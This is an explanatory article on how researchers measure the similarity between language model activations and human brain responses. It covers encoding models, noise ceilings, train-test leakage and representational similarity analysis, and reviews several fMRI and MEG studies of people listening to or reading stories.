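# Language model activations and human brain responses: how similar they are, and what the similarity shows

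## The question and the two systems being compared

Since the late 2010s, researchers have compared language models with the human brain by giving both the same text or speech. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word. As it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can use to predict part of the brain activity that scanners and electrodes record in people who hear or read the same passage. Developers did not design the models to fit brain recordings, so the match needs explaining. Learning from human text may lead a model to process language somewhat as people do, or two quite different systems may agree this far just because they are responding to the same words.

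Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used recordings of three people who listened to podcast stories in an MRI scanner. Each person heard about 95 stories, roughly 20 hours over 20 sessions, and had no task except to listen. To prepare such stories for analysis, one person typed out each story, software matched the transcript to the audio, and a person then checked the timing of every word (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023, *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*). The timing matters because the scanner takes one image of the brain every two seconds, during which a storyteller says about six words.

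Antonello and colleagues ran the transcripts through language models of several sizes and saved the numbers that each model computed at each word. Then, for every voxel (a cube of brain 2.6 millimeters on a side), they fitted a linear regression, called an encoding model, to predict the scanner's signal from those numbers. They used about 33,000 images for the fitting and tested the regressions on stories they had left out. In one listener's best voxels, the predicted and measured signals correlated at up to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Predictions were poor in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the angular gyrus, an area of the parietal lobe that many researchers link to meaning.

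The people in this experiment heard a human voice, with its pauses and changes of tone, while the language models received only the text. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) uses the same method with another openly available model, Pythia-410m.

### What a language model computes

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. At this point, "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. Researchers call a vector that is the same in every context a static embedding.

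The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer contains attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head brings in information from other tokens, usually only the earlier ones, and takes more from those whose vectors best match what the current token's vector calls for. An MLP block is a small neural network that transforms each token's vector by itself. Both add their results to the vector as it passes:

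new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After a few layers, the vector for "bank" is no longer the same in "river bank" and "bank loan", and is called a contextual embedding. The vector that a layer holds for a given token is that layer's activation, and researchers compare these activations with brain responses. The smallest model that Antonello and colleagues used, OPT-125M, has 12 layers with vectors 768 numbers long, which gives about 9,000 numbers per token. The largest, OPT-175B, has 96 layers with vectors 12,288 numbers long, which gives nearly 1.2 million.

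From the last layer's vector the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, works on those probabilities. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, describe the loop: the model predicts a token, the training program compares the prediction with the token that really occurred, and the error travels back through the model to adjust its parameters. In the usual version, the quantity to be made small is the average, over all the tokens in the training text, of

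−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

A model's loss on a token is about 0.7 if it gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01 (using natural logarithms). Some models learn to fill in a hidden token from the words on both sides, but the principle is the same. The formula has no term for grammar, truth or resemblance to a person. If pretraining produces anything human-like, it does so because human-like processing helps to predict human text, or is a by-product of processing that does.

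After pretraining, chatbots are trained further on instructions, human ratings and much else. The OPT and LLaMA models in the scanner study had only been pretrained, which makes models of this kind convenient for studying pretraining specifically.

### What the recordings capture

The brain data in this comparison depend heavily on the instrument used to record them. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) review the main instruments in *Linguistics and Human Brain*.

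Functional MRI (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use oxygen, the body sends them more oxygenated blood than they need, and the scanner detects the resulting change in the blood's magnetic properties. The method covers the whole brain and locates activity to within millimeters, but the blood response lags the neurons by about four to eight seconds, and each image combines the responses to several words. Antonello and colleagues allowed for the lag by giving their regression the activations from two, four, six and eight seconds earlier. The participants are healthy volunteers, usually young, and most studies have only a few. LeBel and colleagues had eight, aged 21 to 34.

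Magnetoencephalography (MEG) also uses volunteers. Sensors around the head record, millisecond by millisecond, the weak magnetic fields produced by electrical currents in neurons. Many arrangements of current inside the head would give the same reading outside it, so researchers have to infer where the activity occurred, with an error of anything from millimeters to centimeters. MEG also misses most activity deep in the brain and on the crowns of its folds.

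Electrocorticography (ECoG) avoids both problems by placing electrodes directly on the surface of the brain, where they record activity at millimeter and sub-millisecond resolution. Because this requires surgery, the participants are not healthy volunteers but patients, mostly with epilepsy and some with tumors, whose doctors need to map the brain before operating. The doctors place the electrodes according to each patient's medical needs, so coverage is patchy and differs between patients. Epilepsy can also change how the brain processes language, since some researchers have found that people with epilepsy use both hemispheres more evenly for it.

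Researchers therefore usually rely on fMRI to show where in the brain a model's activations fit best. They need MEG or ECoG to support claims about timing, such as the claim that the brain anticipates a word before the person hears it.

### The language network

A person following a story hears, remembers and pictures things as well as understanding sentences. Neuroscientists call one set of the brain areas involved the language network. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, place it in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. Researchers find it with a few minutes of scanning, during which the participant reads sentences such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake" and then strings of nonsense such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". The network consists of the frontal and temporal areas that respond more to the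 sentences. Its exact position varies between people, so researchers locate it separately in each participant, but it hardly changes within one person over several years. The network responds to speech, print and sign language, and is active in speaking as well as in understanding.

The language network responds to sentences in much the same places whatever instructions people are given. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, compared six sets of instructions, from pressing a button to judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. They scanned 52 people, each under three to five of the six sets, and found that the same voxels in a given person responded more to sentences each time. Giving people a task mainly activated a second system, the multiple demand network, a group of frontal and parietal areas that become active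 in almost any difficult mental work.

Fedorenko and colleagues report little or no response in the language network when people solve arithmetic problems or logic puzzles or read computer code. The network responded to language at least twice as strongly as to anything else they list. An earlier summary, *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* (2014), notes one exception, a language area in the left middle frontal gyrus that did respond to such tasks. Broca's area, the frontal region that textbooks associate with speech, has language-selective patches right beside general-purpose ones, as *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area* (2012) showed with tests that included addition problems and memory tasks. The patches sit in slightly different places in different people, so averaging many people's scans blurs the two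 kinds together, which can explain why older studies found much more overlap between language and other tasks.

The newest evidence concerns reasoning. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned people while they worked out hidden rules in number lists (for example, 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7) and checked easy or hard syllogisms. The harder reasoning produced little or no extra response in the language network. Working out rules engaged the multiple demand network, and checking syllogisms engaged areas outside both networks. The researchers also tested two people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, who did no better than chance at understanding sentences but reasoned normally on nonverbal tests. Earlier evidence on arithmetic is similar. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated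 in LLMs?*, cite a 2005 study by Varley and colleagues in which patients who had lost most of their grammar could still do nested calculations.

Other patient studies seem to conflict with this. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (2015) links damage in the left posterior temporal cortex to worse reasoning, and *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) finds that difficulty with exact numbers occurred alongside difficulty with language. But a stroke can damage two neighboring systems at once and impair both. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore give more weight to patients who have lost one ability and kept the other, which seems right. Two such patients are enough to show that an adult can reason without much language, although they cannot show whether a child could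 learn to.

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) argue in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* that the whole approach is circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then conclude that it is selective for language. They add that averaging hides a great deal of language processing elsewhere in the brain. The charge of circularity does little to weaken the findings on arithmetic and logic. An area that responded to both sentences and sums would also pass the sentence test, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the network won't respond to sums. Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko have also found the network without any language test, using ordinary fluctuations in brain activity while people rested or listened to music, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Potential language-specific brain network identified*. The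 objection about processing elsewhere in the brain is stronger. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves say that other areas, not the network, connect sentences into a coherent story. Some of the voxels that Antonello and colleagues predicted well were in the precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain that is outside the core network. A good fit during a story may therefore involve more than the processing of sentences.

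This division in the brain complicates the comparison with a model. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is getting the language right, from functional competence, which is using it to reason, calculate or deal with other people. In human adults, the two depend on largely separate brain areas. A language model learns both from the same text, with the same objective, in one stack of layers. It could process sentences as people do but add numbers in a completely different way. Brain scans of people listening to stories provide evidence mostly about how they process sentences.

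### Three meanings of "human-like"

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. The computational level is what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementation level is the physical material that carries out those steps. Marr used a cash register as an illustration. To extend that example, suppose a shopper adds up a grocery bill on paper while the register does the same, and both get $38.65. The shopper writes decimal digits, while the register stores the prices in binary. A second shopper who also writes decimal digits, but adds all the dollars first and then the cents, gets the same total by different steps.

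When someone calls a language model human-like, they may mean that its outputs match those of people. Given "The keys on the cabinet", a person and a model will both continue with "are" and not "is". A stronger claim is that the model and the brain share representations, meaning that they hold the same information, here that the subject is plural, in a similar form. Two systems can produce the same output without sharing representations. An even stronger claim is that the model and the brain share an algorithm, meaning that they get from the words to the verb by the same steps. Two systems can share representations and still use different steps. The claims about representations and algorithms are easy to confuse because both belong to the middle of Marr's three levels of analysis. At the level of implementation, the two systems clearly differ, since models run on computer chips and brains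 are made of living cells.

Researchers compare models with brains to test the second claim. They use encoding models and representational similarity analysis, which measures whether two systems treat the same pairs of words or sentences as alike. They disagree about how firmly these methods can establish the claim. Antonello and colleagues write that if an encoding model predicts brain responses accurately across a range of new stimuli, it "must use similar representations to the brain". Zhang and colleagues more cautiously take successful prediction as evidence that models capture dimensions relevant to human language processing. They want evidence from behavior, timing and causal experiments before anyone draws conclusions about mechanism.

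The question matters for AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, because safety researchers have to anticipate what a model will do in situations where nobody has tested it. If pretraining on human text makes models process information as people do, then human minds are a better guide to models. A researcher looking inside a model for its concept of permission could expect to find something recognizable, and what psychologists know about human error would suggest where the model is likely to go wrong. If pretraining only makes a model's output sound human, these expectations could mislead researchers, especially in unfamiliar situations, where a model that processes information differently from people is most likely to give a different answer.

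## How similarity between a model and a brain is measured

Most studies that compare a language model with a brain report how accurately the model's activations predict the brain recording. Researchers call this accuracy neural predictivity, "brain score" or "brain alignment" (unrelated to AI alignment). The score depends on many decisions about how to prepare the data and test the predictions, and research groups make them differently. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) lists the choices made in four well-known studies, no two of which prepared their data in the same way.

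### Building an encoding model

An encoding model takes the activations of one layer of a language model as input. These activations depend on the preceding words, so researchers have to decide how much earlier text to give the language model. Antonello and colleagues let the context grow to 512 tokens, cut it back to 256 and let it grow again, because processing a separate context for every word would have taken too long with the largest models.

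Researchers next match the words to the brain images. There are about six word vectors per image, and the simplest way to reduce them to one is to keep only the last word's. Researchers can also sum or average the vectors within each two-second window, but then each word counts toward only one image, even if it falls right next to a boundary between windows. LeBel and colleagues use a smoother weighting called a Lanczos filter, in which a word exactly on the boundary counts half toward each image. Binhuraib and colleagues compared these methods on three sets of story recordings, using the activations of GPT-2 small. Keeping only the last word gave the lowest scores on all three, even though its contextual embedding can carry information about the words before it, while the other methods differed little.

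The blood response is slow, so researchers such as Antonello and colleagues give the regression several delayed copies of the features, and it weights each copy separately. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) point out in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* that researchers then don't have to assume blood responds at the same speed everywhere in the brain. In the two datasets with a brain image every two seconds, Binhuraib and colleagues found that adding delays improved predictions until the delays covered roughly 9 to 12 seconds. Further delays helped little or made predictions worse.

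Delays also multiply the number of features. With four delays, the 768 numbers in an OPT-125M activation become 3,072 features. OPT-66B has 36,864, more than the roughly 33,000 images Antonello and colleagues had for fitting. They suspect this is why their scores stopped improving in models above about 30 billion parameters.

ECoG is fast enough that researchers can skip the delays and fit a separate regression for each moment around a word. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026), which uses a speech recognition model, reports a score for every electrode at every time point relative to the start of the word. Scores at negative times measure how well the regression predicts brain activity recorded before the person hears the word, which is called pre-onset encoding.

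The regression itself is nearly always ridge regression. Let X be the table of features, with one row per image, and let y be the signal in one voxel. Ridge regression finds the list of weights b that minimizes

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction, and the second is a penalty on large weights. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, explain why the penalty is necessary. Without it, a regression with more features than images has infinitely many solutions, and most of them predict new data badly. Even with fewer features, strong correlations among them make the weights unstable, and language model activations have many such correlations.

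The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too small, the weights fit noise, and if it is too large, they shrink so far toward zero that useful features have little effect on the prediction. Researchers fit the regression on part of the training data with a range of values for λ and keep the value that best predicts the rest. They repeat the fit for every voxel, and one brain can have more than 80,000. Then they multiply the features of a new story by the weights to get a predicted signal for each voxel.

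### Scoring the predictions

The commonest score is Pearson's correlation between the predicted signal ŷ and the measured signal y:

r = Cov(ŷ, y) / (σ_ŷ σ_y)

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two signals rise and fall together, and σ is each signal's standard deviation. The main alternative is the out-of-sample R²,

R² = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(mean)

where MSE is the mean squared error on the held-out data. MSE(mean) is the error from guessing the training data's average every time. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than that guess, and a negative value is worse.

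Pearson's r and R² can disagree badly because only R² depends on the size of the predicted swings. Suppose a voxel's signal goes 1, −1, 1, −1 and the prediction goes 3, −3, 3, −3. The prediction is always three times the signal, so r is 1. But every prediction is off by 2, which gives a mean squared error of 4, while always predicting the signal's average of 0 gives an error of 1. R² is therefore 1 − 4/1 = −3. When the size of the swings is right, R² is about r², so a correlation of 0.20 means that the model explains about 4% of the variance.

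Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, chose R² because it can be read directly as the share of variance explained. The values are often tiny. When people read short passages in the scanner, GPT2-XL activations predicted responses in their language networks with an average R² of about 0.03. Feghhi and colleagues also counted every negative R² as zero before averaging, so that a few very noisy voxels would not pull the average down. A neuroscientist reviewing a later version of the work in *Open reviews* (2025) objected that this is fairly aggressive, since strongly negative values can reveal a fault in the analysis. The objection seems fair, because if a model predicts nothing and its scores scatter around zero, setting the negative ones to zero makes the average positive.

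Researchers usually also test whether a score is better than chance. LeBel and colleagues cut the measured signal into blocks of ten images, shuffle the blocks many times and count how often the shuffled signal matches the prediction as well as the original does. With enough data, even very weak predictions pass such a test. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* divided the recordings from each of eight listeners into 100 components, which are patterns of activity spread over many voxels. In each person, between 82 and 93 components passed, but the average correlation over all 100 was 0.09 to 0.20.

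The components matching the language network had an average correlation of about 0.52, far above the correlations for single voxels in the same network, even though the listeners and the language model were the same. Pooling many voxels cancels some of their noise, so correlations for a whole network and for a single voxel are not comparable.

### The noise ceiling

A person's brain never responds in exactly the same way twice. An encoding model makes the same prediction each time a story plays, so it can only ever predict the repeatable part of the response. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score that any model could get. For the correlation, it is

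ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n))

where S is the variance of the repeatable signal, N is the variance of the noise, and n is the number of playings that the researchers averaged before scoring.

The repeatable part of a voxel's signal can be very small. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* counted a voxel as responsive to language if at least 5% of its variance was repeatable. In a voxel at that threshold, a perfect model would reach a correlation of only √0.05, or 0.22, on a single playing of the story. It would predict all of the explainable variance, which is only 5% of the total variance. On the average of five playings, the same model would reach 0.46. Antonello and colleagues scored their models against averages of five or ten playings, which is one reason their best correlations are so high.

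To estimate the ceiling, researchers can play the same story several times, split the repetitions into two halves and average the brain responses within each half. If the correlation between the two averages is ρ, the ceiling for the average over all repetitions is √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)). Researchers then divide the model's score by this ceiling.

Dividing by the ceiling often leads to confusion between correlation and variance. Suppose that a model's correlation is 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.30. The model has reached 67% of the ceiling in correlation (0.20/0.30) and 44% in variance (0.04/0.09). Both figures are correct, but only the second is a share of explainable variance. *TRIBE* (2025), which predicts the brain activity of people watching films, reports a correlation of 0.54 after dividing by the ceiling and says that the model captures "54% of explainable variance". Squaring 0.54 gives about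 29%. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) distinguishes the two, dividing correlations by the ceiling and variances by its square.

A related mistake is to trethe limit on explained variance as the limit on correlation, which makes the ceiling too low. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* gives the formula without the square root, as 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which is the limit on explained variance. If ρ is 0.10, that limit is 0.18, while the limit on correlation is 0.43. Anyone who confused the two would treat a model with a correlation of 0.18 as perfect. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) says researchers often make this mistake.

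Noise also affects the estimate of the ceiling, so in noisy voxels a model can score above this supposed maximum. Antonello and colleagues therefore treated any ceiling below 0.25 as 0.25, and LeBel and colleagues set the minimum at 0.3.

Many experiments never repeat a stimulus. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), for example, no participant saw anything twice, so the ceiling had to be estimated from the agreement between different people. Maier and colleagues show mathematically that this tends to make the ceiling too low. Two people's responses to a story may be equally repeatable even though the underlying signals are mixed differently in any given voxel. An encoding model fitted to each person can account for that difference, but a simple comparison between people treats it as noise.

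Maier and colleagues found a similar problem with an extrapolation method introduced by the 2021 benchmark of 43 models. The method estimates a ceiling by predicting one person's response from the responses of a growing number of other people, then extending the curve of results to an infinite number of people. Maier's team argues that the assumed curve flattens too early, which may explain why models so often score above ceilings of this kind. The team tested its mathematics on simulated data and on recordings of people looking at pictures or watching a television episode, so the size of the error in language experiments is still unknown.

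When only a low estimate of the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting a range, from the raw score to the score divided by the ceiling. The model in the earlier example would get 0.20 to 0.67. This range is wide, but it is more informative than "67% of the ceiling" alone because it shows how much of the figure comes from the correction. Even an accurate ceiling doesn't isolate responses to language. If a frightening moment in a story changes every listener's heart rate and this affects the scanner's signal, the change in the signal is repeatable, so it counts as explainable.

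### Keeping the test data separate

A regression's score is meaningful only if the test data are independent of the data used to fit it. This is difficult with brain recordings because of autocorrelation, the tendency of a signal to resemble itself a moment earlier. The blood response to a word lasts for several seconds, so consecutive images look alike whatever the person is hearing. Slow drifts in the scanner's signal have the same effect.

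Shuffled splits assign individual images to the training and test sets at random. Suppose someone reads a four-sentence passage and the signal is high throughout. The third sentence goes into the test set, while the other three stay in the training set. The regression can then predict a high signal for the third sentence just from which passage it belongs to. The model's activations for that sentence carry this information because they depend on the sentences before it. Contiguous splits prevent this shortcut by putting whole passages, stories or long stretches of time into one set or the other.

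To measure the shortcut, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no language. Sentences close together in a passage got similar vectors, and sentences from different passages got unrelated ones. With shuffled splits, these features predicted brain responses better than GPT2-XL's activations did, which undermines some well-known results from the 2021 benchmark. Binhuraib and colleagues compared shuffled and contiguous splits on two story datasets, and shuffling gave much higher scores on both. Discarding the brain images next to each boundary lowered the scores a little further, because contiguous blocks still touch at their ends.

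Many studies avoid the problem. The reviewer in *Open reviews* checked papers from several groups and found that most had used contiguous splits or a separate story, although the reviewer admits choosing papers they already knew. The review also describes stricter tests, such as training and testing on different words or different people. A further safeguard is to clear the language model's context at the start of each test block, so that the first activations don't carry information from the training text.

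A little information about the test set can also leak into the training set in less obvious ways, such as when researchers rescale the features using the average of the whole dataset. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) avoids this by choosing the delays, the penalty and every other setting using only the training data. It also compares the activations with random features that have the same autocorrelation. If the random features predict brain responses as well as the activations do, the activations' score is not evidence about language.

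A language model has dozens of layers, and most researchers fit an encoding model to each one and report the best. Choosing that layer by its score on the test data tends to inflate the reported score, because the top layer's score is partly luck. If 48 layers would all score 0.10 on unlimited data, and each measured score had an independent random error of about 0.02, the best of the 48 would score about 0.145 on average. The inflation is smaller in practice, because neighboring layers have similar activations and so their scores have similar errors, and because averaging over many voxels reduces the error.

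Choosing each model's best layer on the test data also inflates some models' scores more than others. A model with 96 layers has 96 chances at a lucky score, one with 12 layers has 12, and a static embedding such as GloVe has only one. This favors large models over small ones and contextual embeddings over static ones. Feghhi and colleagues chose GPT2-XL's layer this way, though any inflation worked against their argument that simple features explain most of the model's score. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) avoids the problem by selecting each model's layer on the training set and reporting its score on the test set.

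### Separating the activations from simpler features

Activations may predict a voxel well on properly separated data because they represent the meaning of the sentence. They also carry information about how fast the speaker is talking, how long the sentence is and which words are in it. The brain responds to these simpler features too, so they could also explain the prediction. To find out how much the activations add, researchers predict the voxel from the activations and the simpler features together in one regression.

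Ordinary ridge regression handles this poorly because it applies one penalty to everything. Sentence length is one number, while a GPT2-XL activation has 1,600. A penalty strong enough to control the 1,600 can make it too costly to give sentence length the large weight it needs. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* adds that sets of features also differ in their units and in how well they predict. Banded ridge regression gives each set its own penalty, minimizing

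‖y − Σ Xᵢbᵢ‖² + Σ λᵢ‖bᵢ‖²

where each i is one set of features. If a set doesn't help to predict new data, cross-validation (repeated testing on parts of the training data) tends to give it a very large penalty, and its weights shrink almost to zero.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a case from vision in which fitting two sets of features together with banded ridge regression changed the conclusion. People watched films in a scanner, and a list of the objects and actions on screen predicted activity in early visual areas, which process simple properties such as movement. By itself, this result suggested that these areas represent what things are. But certain objects tend to move in certain ways, and when the researchers added a description of the movement, the objects and actions no longer contributed anything to the prediction in these areas.

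Variance partitioning calculates how much variance the activations and simple features each explain uniquely, and how much they share. Suppose activations alone give an R² of 0.06, simple features alone give 0.05, and both together give 0.07. The activations uniquely explain 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02, and the simple features uniquely explain 0.07 − 0.06 = 0.01. The remaining 0.04 is shared, meaning either set can predict it. So simple features could also have produced two-thirds of the activations' score.

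The method can't show whether the shared part reflects a brain response to the simple features or to something more complex that correlates with them. Subtracting the shared part is still the safer way to test a claim about complex processing, because only the unique part is evidence that the simple features can't fully explain the brain's response.

The calculation can give a set of features a negative unique share, because adding features can make predictions of new data worse. Feghhi and colleagues deal with this by keeping the best-scoring combination of features for each voxel. The calculation also requires 2^m − 1 regressions for m sets of features. Three sets need 7, but the 22 sets in one of the film analyses by Dupré la Tour and colleagues would have needed more than four million, so they divided the variance in a different way.

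### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with a brain without fitting one to the other. Researchers take a set of sentences and measure how much the model's activations differ between each pair. They do the same with the brain's responses, usually across the voxels of one region. The usual measure of difference is one minus the correlation between the two patterns. They then check whether pairs that differ more in the model also differ more in the brain.

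Take three sentences: (A) "The dog chased the cat", (B) "The cat chased the dog" and (C) "The dog ran after the cat". Suppose the distances are as follows.

| Pair | Distance in the model | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 0.25 | 0.65 |

In this invented example, sentences A and B are closest in the model because they contain the same words, while A and C are closest in the brain because they mean nearly the same thing. Ranked from smallest to largest, the distances for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 1, 2, 3 in the model and 2, 1, 3 in the brain. The rank correlation is 0.5, which sounds like moderate agreement even though the most similar pair is different in the model and the brain.

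A Pearson correlation on the same six numbers gives −0.18. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) correlates ranks, while *Only Brains Align with Brains* uses Pearson's r. Real studies have far more pairs (243 sentences make 29,403), so the two methods are much less likely to contradict each other like this, but a single RSA figure can still hide the most important disagreement.

### How much freedom each measure allows

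RSA uses the activations unchanged, whereas ridge regression can weight them differently for each voxel. If one number in each activation varies a hundred times more than the rest and has no counterpart in the brain, it can dominate the distances and greatly lower the RSA score. Ridge regression can give that number a weight near zero and use the others. A good ridge score therefore shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the relevant information, but most of what the model represents could still have no counterpart in the brain.

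RSA is stricter in this sense, but a low RSA score doesn't prove a real difference. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that two networks that do the same job can look quite different under RSA because of features irrelevant to the task. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* therefore repeats its RSA after removing the few directions along which activations vary most, to see whether the result depends on them. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) uses both standard RSA and a compromise, which fits a linear regression first and then applies RSA to its predictions.

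Researchers can also use a more flexible method than a weighted sum to predict brain responses. *Mind the Gap* (2025) replaced the linear regression with small neural networks and consistently predicted fMRI responses better. But Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that the pixels of a photograph contain everything needed to work out what it shows. A powerful enough network could therefore use raw pixels to predict responses in a brain area that recognizes objects, but this wouldn't show that pixels represent objects as the brain does. The more computation the fitting method adds, the less its success reveals about the model. Linear regression limits that computation, although it remains disputed whether a good linear fit can identify the right model of the brain.

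The choice of measure affects which models look most brain-like. *Contravariance Theory* cites a 2024 comparison in which ridge and RSA scores correlated at 0.73 across a collection of models, so the rankings were similar but far from identical. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) counts about 100 similarity measures in current software and applies several of them to recordings from nonhuman primates. The measures differed in which networks they ranked closest to the brain.

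## fMRI studies of people listening to stories and reading

Researchers were predicting brain responses to stories before they had good language models. Huth and colleagues (2016), in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, scanned seven people who listened to more than two hours of autobiographical stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. They used regression to predict the signal in each voxel from a static embedding of each word, a list of 985 numbers computed from how often words occur near one another in a large collection of English text. Words with related meanings, such as "mother" and "father", have similar embeddings, so the regression's weights show which kinds of words are associated with a stronger signal in each voxel. The researchers used these weights to draw an atlas of word meaning across the cortex. Most areas responded to groups of related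 concepts, and the layout was consistent across listeners.

Static embeddings leave out word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give a regression almost the same input.

### Adding context

Jain and Huth (2018), in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, used fMRI recordings of six people listening to the same kind of stories, but replaced the static embedding with activations from an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained the LSTM to predict the next word on about 20 million words of Reddit comments, which are closer to spoken stories than most written text is. Each of its three layers produced 985 numbers per word, the same as the static embedding, so neither had the advantage of more features.

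Jain and Huth varied the layer and the number of preceding words, from 0 to 19, which gave 60 versions of the features. Nearly all of them predicted the responses to a separate ten-minute story better than the static embedding did. Predictions improved with more context, up to about 10 to 15 words. The researchers report the variance explained summed over every voxel in the brain, which is enough to rank the features but doesn't show how well they predict the response of a typical voxel.

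Some of the improvement came from better vectors for single words, since the LSTM's first layer beat the static embedding even with no preceding words. To isolate the effect of context, Jain and Huth replaced the real preceding words with random ones. They also swapped the contexts of two occurrences of the same word, so that "dog" in "this is my dog" got the context from "I saw the dog". Both changes made the predictions worse, which is good evidence that the real context matters. However, neighboring words in a story have nearly the same context, so the real features change slowly, as the blood response does. Scrambling the contexts removes this smoothness along with the meaning, which may explain some of the decline.

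*Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) tested four networks, including the transformers BERT and Transformer-XL and the LSTM-based ELMo. Eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in the scanner, one word every half second for 45 minutes. For each voxel, the researchers checked whether the regression could identify which of two 40-second passages the person had been reading. Guessing would be right half the time.

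A vector for the latest word alone predicted activity mainly in parts of the temporal lobe that respond to isolated words as well as to sentences. Activations that covered the last ten words also predicted activity in these areas and, for three of the four networks, in areas that had responded consistently only to longer stretches of language in an earlier experiment. With more than 15 words of context, the middle layers of each multi-layer network gave the best predictions. Predictions from the deepest layers improved steeply over the first ten words of context and then got worse. Only Transformer-XL, a network designed for long texts, kept improving as the context grew.

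Toneva and Wehbe then replaced BERT's learned attention with a plain average over all the tokens, one layer at a time. In the first six layers, this improved the brain predictions for contexts of up to 25 words. They also report that the altered models did significantly better on 8 of 13 tests of grammatical agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", but that total combines the results of several models. The model with an altered sixth layer did better on four of the tests, and its accuracy on another fell from 79% to 74%. The result for the brain predictions is more informative, because if a plain average fits the brain better than the attention pattern BERT learned, a good fit in those layers can't be evidence that the brain selects words the way BERT does.

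Listening and reading studies seem to measure much the same thing after the initial processing of sound or print. In *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening* (2024), the same people heard and read the same stories, with each word shown on screen for exactly as long as the narrator took to say it. Brain areas that depended on longer stretches of language during listening also did so during reading, as did areas that depended on shorter stretches.

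### "Partial" convergence in 102 readers

With six or eight participants, researchers can map each brain in detail but can't say much about people in general. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) used recordings of 102 Dutch speakers, who each spent about an hour in an fMRI scanner and another hour in MEG. Each person read 120 isolated sentences of 9 to 15 words. Caucheteux and King trained 36 small transformer designs with up to 12 layers, all on the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia, and saved each model at about 100 points during training. Because the training text was the same, any difference in how well the models fit the brain recordings must come from their design or training.

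Caucheteux and King found that activations from a middle layer predicted the fMRI signal with an average correlation of only 0.048 across the brain, and the MEG signal with one of 0.041. In a voxel with a correlation of 0.048, the model explains about 0.2% of the variance. Unlike Antonello and colleagues, who got their 0.82 in one listener's best voxels, Caucheteux and King averaged over the whole brain, including many areas that hardly respond to language, and predicted the response to a single reading of each sentence.

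They also estimated a noise ceiling by predicting each person's responses from those of the other readers. The ceiling was 0.060 for fMRI, so the model reached 80% of it in correlation, or 64% in variance. For MEG, the ceiling was 0.020 and the model scored twice that, which would be impossible if the ceiling were accurate. Maier and colleagues argue that comparisons between people set the ceiling too low. That would explain the MEG result, and it makes the 80% figure doubtful as well.

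Most of the models' fit to brain responses came from information about single words. In the left superior temporal gyrus, one of the main language areas, the models' word-embedding layer reached a correlation of 0.052. Activations from a middle layer, which include context, added about 0.012 there and 0.016 in the inferior frontal cortex. These gains from context were small but highly consistent across participants.

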